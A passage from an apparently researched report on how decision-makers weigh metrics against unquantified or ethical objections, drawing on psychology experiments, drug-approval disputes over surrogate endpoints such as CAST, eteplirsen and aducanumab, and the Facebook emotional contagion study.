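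The fluency explanation suggests that an objection would count for more if it were easier to compare. Chang and colleagues leave this for future research. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises anyone who can't quantify an attribute to stress its magnitude. Its example is a doctor who must explain quality of life to a patient alongside life expectancy. The advice is sensible, but an objector who exaggerates could follow it as easily as an honest one.

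### Numbers without a reference point

People sometimes neglect a number and act on a defect described in words. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller dictionary. These students couldn't judge whether 20,000 entries was a lot, because they didn't know how many a music dictionary usually has, but they knew that a torn cover was bad.

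Hsee calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without a comparison. In another experiment, 112 students set salaries for candidates for a programming job. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, although that difference could have been chance. Students who saw only one candidate offered clearly more to the one with better grades. They said they had a good idea what the grades meant but little idea what 10 or 70 programs meant.

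One sentence of context can prevent the reversal. Hsee asked 202 students to price CD players that differed in how many discs they held and how much they distorted the sound. Few students knew whether 0.01% distortion was good, and the usual reversal appeared. Other students read an extra sentence saying that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Their prices were higher for the player with the better sound, whether they saw one player or both.

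Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets rated a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set of 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set included every piece in the smaller one. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. The experiments were small and used students, but the pattern has held up well. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later helped review many studies with similar reversals.

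A company that runs thousands of A/B tests knows whether a 0.5% gain in return visits is large, but it probably doesn't know whether it's unusual for two of six testers to say the tone was off. Someone could tell managers in one sentence how often testers say such things, as Hsee did with the range of distortion. Managers could also try the new version next to the old one instead of reading about the new one alone. Nobody in these experiments was judging an ethical objection, so it's a guess that these steps would help, but they would be easy to try.

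### Do managers do this too?

Most of Chang and colleagues' participants took part online and decided alone, whereas people in a launch meeting can argue with each other. Many earned 32 cents for a two-minute survey. Few of the unquantified attributes were ethical, and no one in the main experiments argued that an option was wrong. Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect may reverse in moral decisions, because people may find it distasteful to put numbers on such decisions and lean too heavily on qualitative information. For this report, testing that possibility would be more useful than another experiment on hotel choices.

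Managers who are considering putting an established brand on a new type of product can easily produce figures for sales growth and market share, but they can usually describe the danger to the brand only in words. Roberto (2026) asks whether they pay less attention to the danger for that reason, but offers no data.

The nearest test with real managers addressed a slightly different question. Dai, Kuang and Tang (2018), in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, asked 71 managers from an executive course at a Chinese university to rate the heads of two distribution centers. One head had beaten the targets by about 10% on measures taken from company records, such as use of warehouse space, and by about 5% on measures scored by a regional vice president, such as handling emergencies. The other head had the reverse results. The researchers told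 the managers that the vice president's scores had proved about as accurate and reliable as the records. The managers still gave the head who did better on the measures from company records an average of 82.5 points out of 100, and the other head 80.8.

A second experiment, with 40 managers, varied only the source of an innovation score, which was project records for some managers and the vice president for others. The ratings differed in the expected direction, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, even on a one-tailed test. An effect of less than two points out of 100 would change a decision only when the candidates were close.

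The managers in these experiments favored numbers that came from records over numbers that came from a person. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a belief that information is more scientific if no human judgment went into it. If an objector scores a worry as 7 out of 10, managers may therefore still give that score less weight than a figure from a server log, even if both have been equally reliable in the past.

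### Paid by the measure

Managers at many companies also have a personal stake in the metric. Klein (2013), in *Field Experiment in Multitasking*, discusses a study by Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka that tested the effect of such a stake in Chinese factories. Klein explains that workers judged on objective criteria favor tasks with measurable output over equally important tasks that are harder to measure. Those workers may have understood that the other tasks mattered but favored the measured ones for the money.

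Surrogation is a different problem, in which people treat a measure of a goal as if it were the goal. Suppose a hotel chain wants loyal guests and tracks loyalty with a survey score. A manager is surrogating if she rejects a change that would bring more guests back because it would lower the score. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) used two experiments to test whether tying pay to measures makes surrogation more likely. Participants surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several measures of the same goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

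*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) also tested the effect of pay, with 80 people recruited online instead of managers. Participants with performance pay surrogated more than those with fixed pay. The experiment found no difference between participants whose imaginary company had a controlling culture and those whose company had a flexible one, but with so few people divided among four groups, it could easily have missed one.

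These results complicate Kohavi and Longbotham's advice to use one overall evaluation criterion. Even if the criterion combines several goals, a product manager whose bonus depends on it sees one score, and may sincerely come to believe that a harm outside the score is irrelevant to the job. Paying people on several measures of the goal, or not tying pay to the criterion at all, would reduce this risk while keeping most of the benefits of testing. Involving the team in deciding what the product is for may also help.

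### Business decisions and ethical decisions

Kelman relied on anecdotes to argue that pricing a thing changes how people value it. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, provide experimental evidence of a similar effect. Participants imagined that they worked in an industry that emitted toxic gas and had to decide whether to cooperate in reducing it. Some faced weak penalties for not cooperating, and others faced none. Those who faced the weak penalties cooperated less.

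The second of the three studies suggests a reason. Penalties made people more likely to see the decision as a business decision than as an ethical one. Someone who would otherwise have to ask whether it's right to pollute can instead ask whether polluting is worth the fine, and when the fine is small, the answer is often yes.

Tenbrunsel and Messick asked people how they saw the decision instead of assigning them a view of it, so some participants may have called it a business decision to excuse a choice they had already made. In *It's Just Business*, Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022) addressed this, the earlier paper's main weakness, by putting people into a business or an ethical frame of mind. They found that the frame affected how much people misrepresented information to a counterpart. People in the two frames also differed in how much they weighed costs against benefits, how much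 they cared about others, and how abstractly they thought. In three further studies, the researchers could make misrepresentation more or less common by changing these habits of thought. Tenbrunsel worked on both papers, so the second isn't an independent replication.

Suppose a company deducts half a point from a product's launch score for every unresolved ethical concern. If the experiments are a good guide, some teams will accept the deduction and treat it as permission to ignore the concern. They couldn't do this under a rule that blocks the launch until a named person has answered the concern in writing. This comparison is an extrapolation, because neither paper tested how companies score their launches.

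### When formulas predict better than experts

Most of the experiments described so far suggest that people give numbers too much weight, but older research found that experts give them too little when making predictions. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behavior that compared predictions based on expert judgment with predictions of the same outcomes from formulas that applied fixed rules to the evidence.

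On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favors the formula if it is cheaper. The formulas' advantage held even against experienced experts. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews, which are about as close as this research gets to a tester's impression of a chatbot.

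This is strong evidence against letting managers override a well-tested formula whenever its result feels wrong. Managers can still take human impressions into account, because a formula can use a tester's rating as one of its inputs. The studies compare methods of combining evidence, and somebody still has to decide what evidence to collect.

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, gave the best-known example of a justified exception to a formula. The formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and it is right most weeks. This week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for the injury. But in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions make far too many. A manager who hears that "this update is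 different" should therefore ask what specific fact the metric omits. One such fact, which someone can check, would be that the update flatters people who say they are ill.

These findings help little with harms that the outcome measure omits, because researchers need a record of what happened to tell whether the expert or the formula was right. Suppose a formula predicts which salespeople will sell the most, and an interviewer objects that one candidate will bully colleagues. The formula may well predict sales better, but if the company doesn't record bullying, researchers can't learn from sales figures whether the interviewer was right. If the company starts recording it, a formula may turn out to predict bullying better than interviewers do. The research is therefore a good reason to record the outcomes that objectors predict, but it doesn't justify dismissing objections about outcomes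 that nobody has recorded.

The record of failed product ideas has the same gap. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that a third of Microsoft's ideas improved their metric, a third had no clear effect, and a third made things worse. At Bing and Google, only about 10% to 20% of experiments produced positive results, partly because most of the easy improvements to these products had already been made. A low success rate there therefore doesn't prove that the staff have worse judgment than people elsewhere.

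An objector who predicted that every idea would lower its metric would therefore have been right only about a third of the time. But the figures don't show how many of the successful third did harm that nobody measured.

Low success rates should also make people slightly suspicious of good results. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help and 900 do nothing. A typical test detects 80 of the 100 and gives a false positive for about 2.5% of the 900, or roughly 22. So about 22 of the 102 apparent successes, more than a fifth, are flukes. An objector who simply doubts that a feature works will therefore sometimes be right even after a successful test, and the company can check by running the test again.

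Nobody seems to have kept a record like Kohavi's for the people who object to ideas. A company could easily start one by asking a few employees whether they expect the metric to fall before each test is run. After a few hundred tests, it would know whose warnings were more accurate than chance, at least for harms the metric measures.

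## Clinical trials with good surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers can sometimes follow patients long enough to learn whether a better surrogate endpoint came with longer or healthier lives, whereas companies seldom learn how a successful launch affected the outcomes they didn't measure. In several well-documented cases, the surrogate improved but patients didn't live longer or healthier lives. In some of those cases, people had objected beforehand that the surrogate wasn't enough.

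### What makes a surrogate valid

Suppose that among patients with a lung infection, those who cough most are most likely to die. A doctor can then use coughing to decide who needs a hospital bed. But a syrup that stops the cough won't save anyone if it doesn't treat the infection, and it may do harm if coughing clears the lungs. So a drug's effect on coughing doesn't predict its effect on death here, even though coughing itself predicts death.

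The second test of a valid surrogate is whether the treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome patients care about. To check this, researchers need several randomized trials that measured both. They calculate the two effects in each trial, then see whether the effects rise and fall together across trials. A strong correlation among individual patients can't replace this comparison. According to Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, FDA guidance is similar in that the most persuasive evidence for a surrogate is that a drug which affects it also affects a clinical outcome.

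Cholesterol failed as a surrogate endpoint for hormone therapy after menopause. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, so many doctors expected it to protect the heart. In a randomized trial, however, women who took estrogen and progestin had more cardiac events than women on placebo.

Some surrogate endpoints predict clinical outcomes well. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. Even with a good surrogate, a drug may lower blood pressure too little to matter, or cause more harm in other ways than it prevents.

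### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors knew that these patients died at about four times the usual rate. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well. US regulators approved both for serious arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, and doctors also prescribed them to people with few or no symptoms, hoping to prevent sudden death.

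The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987 to test whether this worked. DeMets and Friedman describe the design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Each patient first tried one or more of encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, an excellent result on the metric, could enter the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

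The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. They published first results that August in a *Preliminary report* (1989) and fuller ones in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991):

| Report | Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Death from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
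| 1989 | Death from arrhythmia or nonfatal cardiac arrest | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| 1991 | Death or cardiac arrest from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| 1991 | Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 of 755 (5.7%) | 16 of 743 (2.2%) |

The 1991 abstract counts all 89 of these patients as dead, but DeMets and Friedman's breakdown shows that doctors had resuscitated eight of them, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. By either count, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

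An ordinary doctor would have had trouble noticing the extra deaths. Fainting, angina and heart failure were no more common in patients on the drugs. These patients died more often, but a doctor with twenty of them would have expected one or two deaths in ten months on the drugs and perhaps one without them. Pratt and Moye write in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the result was especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia in the first place.

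A much smaller trial had already produced a warning. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* describes how, in 1980, a British group led by the cardiologist John Hampton gave heart attack patients either a placebo or lorcainide, a similar drug. Lorcainide suppressed arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and, according to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, noted that they hadn't designed the study to measure survival. The trial wasn't published until 1993.

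Experts had also objected before regulators accepted the surrogate. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes research by the philosopher Bennett Holman on this dispute. The FDA and drug companies held a conference on whether trials of these drugs should count deaths or only extra beats. The cardiologist who led it had industry support and, on Holman's account, repeatedly blocked critical discussion of the surrogate. The FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as the endpoint, although several of its own staff acknowledged that this didn't guarantee any benefit to patients. Leefmann assumes this account is correct without testing it. If it is correct, the conference failed to act on the predictive objection, and its outcome then looked to other doctors like a consensus.

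### An ethical objection to the placebo

Michael Lauer, an NIH official and cardiologist, recalled in 2018 that many doctors thought CAST itself would be unethical, because they thought the drugs so obviously worked. Van De Graaff (2009), in *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, goes further, saying that some prominent cardiologists called it malpractice to withhold the drugs. Both accounts came decades later, and Van De Graaff gets the dates of the trial wrong, so it's hard to know how widespread the view was. But the two agree that doctors objected to the placebo on ethical grounds.

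The objection was sound in principle, because a doctor who knows that a drug saves lives shouldn't replace it with a placebo for the sake of research. But the doctors were wrong that these drugs saved lives, and their only evidence was the surrogate. If the skeptics had given way, the patients assigned to the placebo would have gone on taking drugs that more than doubled their risk of death.

These doctors would presumably have dropped their objection if they had known how the trial would turn out. That makes it a predictive objection, though they stated it as a matter of medical duty. An example of an objection of principle would be that doctors were giving patients drugs without telling them the drugs were unproven.

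When someone objects that delaying a product would be wrong because it helps people, managers should ask how anyone knows it helps. If the evidence is the same metric that managers would use the delay to check, the ethical objection adds no evidence beyond that metric.

### The committee that could see the deaths

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who review a trial's results while it is running. Patients and their doctors don't know who is on the drug, and the investigators don't see the results for each treatment group, so often only the committee has the information needed to object. The CAST committee was independent of both the investigators and the manufacturers.

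The committee first met in March 1987, before any patient had enrolled. The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, because they weren't trying to show that the drugs were harmful. The committee demanded stronger evidence of benefit and also set a boundary for harm, a gap in deaths at which it would consider stopping the trial. DeMets and Friedman remark that the members didn't expect to need this boundary.

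In September 1988, the committee saw that 3 of 576 patients in one arm and 19 of 571 in the other had died suddenly. To stay objective, the members had chosen to see the arms labeled only as X and Y. These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected over the whole trial, so they decided to stay blinded and meet again in six months. By January, the coordinating center saw that the gap was growing. In March, the committee learned which arm was which and asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the hospitals for unreported deaths. In April, it recommended stopping both drugs.

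In hindsight, the September count of 3 deaths against 19 had already crossed the boundary for harm. But hospitals were slow to report deaths, and with the late reports included, the September count was 10 against 22, which did not cross it. If the committee had stopped the trial on the earlier count, its evidence would have weakened as the late reports arrived, and doctors who believed in the drugs might have kept prescribing them. Waiting probably killed some patients in the trial, but it may have saved more outside it. The committee had to weigh these two groups using its own judgment, not a statistical boundary.

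*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that manufacturers estimated more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs when the news came out. Many doctors were furious that their patients had heard it on television first. Officials replied that informing doctors separately would have taken months and might have led to more deaths.

The trial continued with moricizine, and the organizers added a placebo group to the two-week period in which patients first tried the drug. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo. The original trial could not have detected this difference, because every patient had taken an active drug during the tryout period.

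People can also generalize too far from such a result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's findings to many kinds of heart disease that the trial never tested.

### Eteplirsen

CAST involved a surrogate that nobody had validated. In the dispute over eteplirsen, both sides accepted the surrogate but disagreed about how large a change in it would help patients.

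Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells lack dystrophin, a protein that protects the cells from strain, so they lose the ability to walk in childhood or adolescence and usually die between their teens and their thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to make muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with suitable mutations. A 2013 paper on the drug's first trial, in 12 boys, reported dramatic increases in dystrophin. At the FDA's request, three pathologists reread the images used to measure dystrophin without knowing which treatment each boy had received, and their results were much less favorable.

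A later trial measured dystrophin properly in 12 other boys. After 48 weeks, it had risen by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level. The increase was statistically significant, and everyone at the FDA accepted that the drug had caused it. But Ellis Unger, who directed the office that reviewed the drug, argued in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016) that the increase was far too small. He noted that experts had proposed about 10% as the minimum for a measurable benefit, and compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch of snow from a sidewalk covered in ten inches. The boys in the first trial, after more than three years on the drug, were declining about as fast as untreated boys.

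The FDA held a public meeting of outside advisers on the drug in April 2016, before it had results from the later trial. Fifty-two people spoke, and Fortune (2016) reports that nearly all urged approval. One young patient begged the agency not to let him die early. The advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, which requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict benefit. They also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results didn't show the drug worked. Duchenne UK's *FDA AdComm for Eteplirsen* says parents' testimony moved the three who abstained.

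Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug center, decided to approve the drug anyway. Unger's review team unanimously opposed approval, and he told her that, as far as he knew, no center director had ever overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked. Unger appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgment, and the FDA announced the approval in September 2016.

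Unger's appeal raises scientific doubts about the small increase in dystrophin, the unreliable early measurements and the lack of any visible effect on the boys. His ethical objections are that the FDA would be giving desperate families false hope in a "scientifically elegant placebo", and that it's wrong to prescribe a dose too low to work when the disease is fatal. These depend on the scientific doubts, since the hope isn't false if eteplirsen works. His objection to the precedent depends less on whether the drug works. He thought approval would teach the public that lobbying and intimidation could replace data, and an agency that approved a drug because of such pressure would have acted badly even if the drug later proved effective.

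### The case for early access

Woodcock told the advisers that drug reviewers work hard to avoid approving a drug that doesn't work and give much less thought to rejecting one that does. Patients bear most of the consequences of the second mistake, and they have traditionally had little say in the approval standards. If a boy stops walking at eleven while researchers run another trial, and the drug turns out to work, he can't recover the years of walking he lost.

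She also argued from the purpose of accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 for serious diseases, accepting from the start that it would sometimes get it wrong. If officials approved only drugs almost certain to succeed, the program would be no different from ordinary approval. In 2012, Congress told the agency to be flexible with these drugs and to consider what patients think. Eteplirsen seemed fairly safe, no other approved drug treated the disease itself, and nobody had shown a minimum useful level of dystrophin. An average could also hide a few boys who responded well, for whom six more months of walking would mean a great deal. In a letter published by UCLA (2016), a group of Duchenne specialists told Woodcock that the evidence met the legal standard.

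The FDA's accelerated approval program has had great successes. In 2001, the FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib because it cleared cancerous cells from patients' blood and bone marrow. Later trials confirmed that it turned a usually fatal cancer into one that most patients live with for decades. More patients would have died if the FDA had waited for survival data before approving it.

Woodcock and Unger were partly answering different questions. If the benefit of a working drug would be 19 times as great as the burden of useless weekly infusions, the drug is worth taking when its chance of working is just over 5%. Many parents would accept those odds, but few people would call 5% "reasonably likely", which is the standard the law sets. Unger allowed that some patients might benefit, but he disputed that the burden was small, since boys on steroids would receive infusions through catheters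 for years and some would get serious infections.

Woodcock also gave the FDA's dispute board a weaker reason, that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and might run out of money for its other drugs without an approval. Sarepta's finances aren't evidence of whether 0.3% more dystrophin helps a boy to walk, though a financially healthy company may well help future patients. BioPharma Dive reports that Califf reviewed her conduct and found that she hadn't given in to pressure.

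The approval required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm that the drug preserved movement. By 2019 the company was behind on that trial and was appealing the FDA's rejection of golodirsen, a sister drug that targeted other mutations but relied on the same surrogate. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes how Unger objected again, this time also citing infections and kidney damage, and another official overruled him. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that the confirmatory trial of golodirsen and a third drug of the same type had missed its main goal. Boys on the drugs did not climb four steps faster than boys on placebo by a statistically significant margin. This is evidence against the idea that small increases in dystrophin are enough, though it doesn't settle whether eteplirsen works.

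### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. It then added the data that had come in since that analysis and found that, in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose did not slow decline. About a third of patients on that dose developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

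In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's statisticians also opposed approval. These objections were mostly scientific, since a favorable result in one of two identical trials might be luck, especially when the analysis came after the trials had ended.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who by then ran the agency's drug center, acknowledged that the drug's benefit remained uncertain, but it clearly removed amyloid plaques, and the agency judged that removal reasonably likely to help patients. Officials had told the advisers in November 2020 that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the advisers never voted on whether it was a good enough one to justify approval. Three of the advisers resigned,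 including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation.

The case for approval resembled Woodcock's. Alzheimer's destroys people's minds, existing drugs only eased the symptoms for a while, and patients with early disease might be past help by the time another trial ended. Patient groups made this argument forcefully, and it deserved to be taken seriously. But Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to cover it only for patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation criticized the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, ending the confirmatory trial before it produced a result.

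The evidence for amyloid as a surrogate is now somewhat stronger than the evidence for aducanumab itself. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 0.45 points on the same scale in a trial of about 1,800 people, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. Doctors still disagree about whether patients can notice a difference that small. Aducanumab's critics had good reason to say that its trials didn't prove a benefit, but the lecanemab result is evidence against those who also called amyloid irrelevant.

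### Elevidys

Sarepta's next Duchenne drug, Elevidys, is a gene therapy that makes muscle produce a miniature version of dystrophin. In May 2023, outside advisers voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval based on this protein, although FDA reviewers doubted that the protein predicted any benefit. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA center that regulates gene therapies, sided with the advisers and approved the drug for boys aged four and five.

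That October, the confirmatory trial missed its main goal, a better score for movement. Some secondary measures, such as the time it took to stand up from the floor, looked better. Marks found these convincing, and in June 2024 he overruled his reviewers again and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

In 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping the drug in July, and the company refused at first but then paused all shipments. Within days, the agency allowed treatment to resume for boys who could still walk. In November, it added its strongest safety warning to the label and limited its approval to patients who can walk.

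The deaths change the argument for taking a chance on the drug, which depends on the drug being fairly safe, but they don't show that the reviewers were right about its benefits. A boy who receives a gene therapy also can't undo it if a later trial has disappointing results, whereas a boy on weekly infusions can stop.

### How often later trials confirm a benefit

Audits of every approval in a period give a fairer picture than these disputes, which are famous because they went badly or divided the FDA. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA. Among the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 that had more than five years of follow-up, 20 (43%) had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, companies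 had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided.

The gap between 43% and 63% comes mostly from different standards for confirmation. The FDA often accepts delayed tumor growth, which is itself a surrogate for survival. The gap was wider in two older studies of the same 93 accelerated approvals for cancer. FDA researchers reported in 2018 that the benefit had been verified for 55% of them, while Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 20%.

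The strict figure is probably too pessimistic, because patients in the placebo or comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which makes any difference in survival harder to detect. Kesselheim, who worked on both of the critical audits, is also the adviser who resigned over aducanumab, although this is no reason to doubt the counts. The audits found that when FDA officials judged a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, proof that patients live longer or better arrived within several years in fewer than half of cases. They cover cancer, where tumors are easier to measure than dystrophin, and they don't record which approvals somebody had opposed, so they can't show how often the objectors were right.

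### What gives an objection force

A data monitoring committee has the strongest position because it sees the real outcome and can recommend stopping a trial before anyone has sold the drug based on that trial. Formally, it only advises the sponsor, but a sponsor that ignored 56 deaths against 22 would have to explain itself to every regulator and patient involved.

An advisory committee has less power. The FDA writes the committee's questions and may ignore its vote. The nearly unanimous aducanumab vote did not concern the surrogate. Before the eteplirsen meeting, Woodcock asked for a longer public hearing than usual, and a member of the review team told Borio's board that officials refused the team's request for a second day to make up the time. The member also thought that by the end of an emotional meeting, the advisers had forgotten the legal standard. It was right to hear from patients,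 since their lives were at stake, but the advisers couldn't learn from their testimony whether 0.3% was enough.

Staff who disagree can file a formal appeal, as Unger did. The board that heard his appeal, which Borio chaired, could examine only whether he had been able to make his case, and it found that he had. It noted in its report that no formal process at any level had reviewed whether he was right. The drug center did have a procedure for that, a panel that would typically include one expert from a list supplied by the objector and, if possible, one from outside the agency. Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip it because Woodcock had already made up her mind. In May, before seeing drafts of the team's final reviews, she had told the team that she intended to approve the drug, and some of them then stopped offering comments. An appeal that considers only whether staff had a chance to speak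 will miss this problem.

The FDA published the whole dispute, including Unger's memo and the board's criticism, whereas most companies keep overruled objections private. Publication didn't change the decision, but it let doctors and insurers read the objections and judge the drug for themselves.

Required confirmatory trials should eventually settle the predictive objections, if companies finish them and regulators act on the results. Unger noted in 2016 that the FDA had never managed to force a drug off the market over a failed confirmatory trial. It first did so in 2023, with Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, more than four years after the trial ended without showing a benefit.

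Approval also makes the trial harder to run. Few parents will enroll a son in a study that might give him a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. Sarepta had said a placebo trial of eteplirsen was unfeasible even before it applied for approval. Unger blamed the misleading 2013 paper for this, because it had raised the expectations of families, who came to see the placebo much as some cardiologists had before CAST. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, while families still have a reason to join.

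## The Facebook emotional contagion study and experiments without consent

Families in Sarepta's trials had knowingly enrolled their sons, whereas Facebook ran an experiment on the emotions of 689,003 users in January 2012 without their knowledge. The measured effects were tiny, but when a scientific journal published the study two years later, many people objected that Facebook should never have run it.

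### What Facebook changed and measured

Facebook's News Feed shows users a selection of their friends' posts, because friends write more than most people can read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company altered that selection for one week. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Facebook then left out positive posts for some users and negative posts for others, each with a probability between 10% and 90% that depended on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

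The outcome metric was the percentage of positive and negative words in users' own updates. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among users who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Because each group had about 155,000 people, even these small differences were statistically significant. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words, which a company that depends on engagement would probably care about more.

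These numbers don't measure how anybody felt. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes John Grohol's complaint that the researchers trusted their software without discussing its limitations. A program that only counts words will score "I am not happy" as positive. Users may also write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends seem sad, without feeling any worse. Kramer and his co-authors reply that the word counts correlate with people's own reports of well-being, and that mere copying can't explain why users who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. A change in mood is therefore plausible, but nobody asked the users how they felt.

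The averages are even less informative about vulnerable people. Negative words may have risen by 0.04 points for everyone, or by 4 points for one user in a hundred and not at all for the rest. The analysis included only people who posted at least once that week, so it left out anyone who felt too low to post. The paper reports no separate results for people with depression, and Facebook later acknowledged that the users may have included minors. The experiment didn't show that anyone was harmed, but it couldn't have detected serious harm to a few users.

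In the paper, the researchers argued that the effect mattered for public health, since even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. After the outcry, Kramer stressed that the experiment had only slightly changed the feeds of about one user in 2,500. Both descriptions can be true, but a review board would want to hear beforehand about an effect that might matter for public health.

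### Who reviewed the study

According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry disputed this in a July 2014 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (University of Maryland, 2014). The policy in force during the experiment didn't contain the word "research", which Facebook added later. Neither version described the experiment or its risks, or gave users a way to decline.

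The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), required approval from the researchers' institutional review board. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium, collects conflicting accounts of what happened. Cornell said that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results. Its board therefore concluded that he wasn't directly engaged in human research and that no review was needed. Yet the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, had been worried about the ethics, but the researchers told her that their university's board had approved the study. She thought the journal shouldn't second-guess the board.

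A former Facebook employee quoted by Grimmelmann and Henry said that no review board oversaw such studies at the time, and that data scientists could run almost any test that didn't annoy users. So Fiske relied on Cornell, Cornell relied on the fact that Facebook had done the work, and apparently nobody responsible for protecting the participants considered whether the experiment was acceptable.

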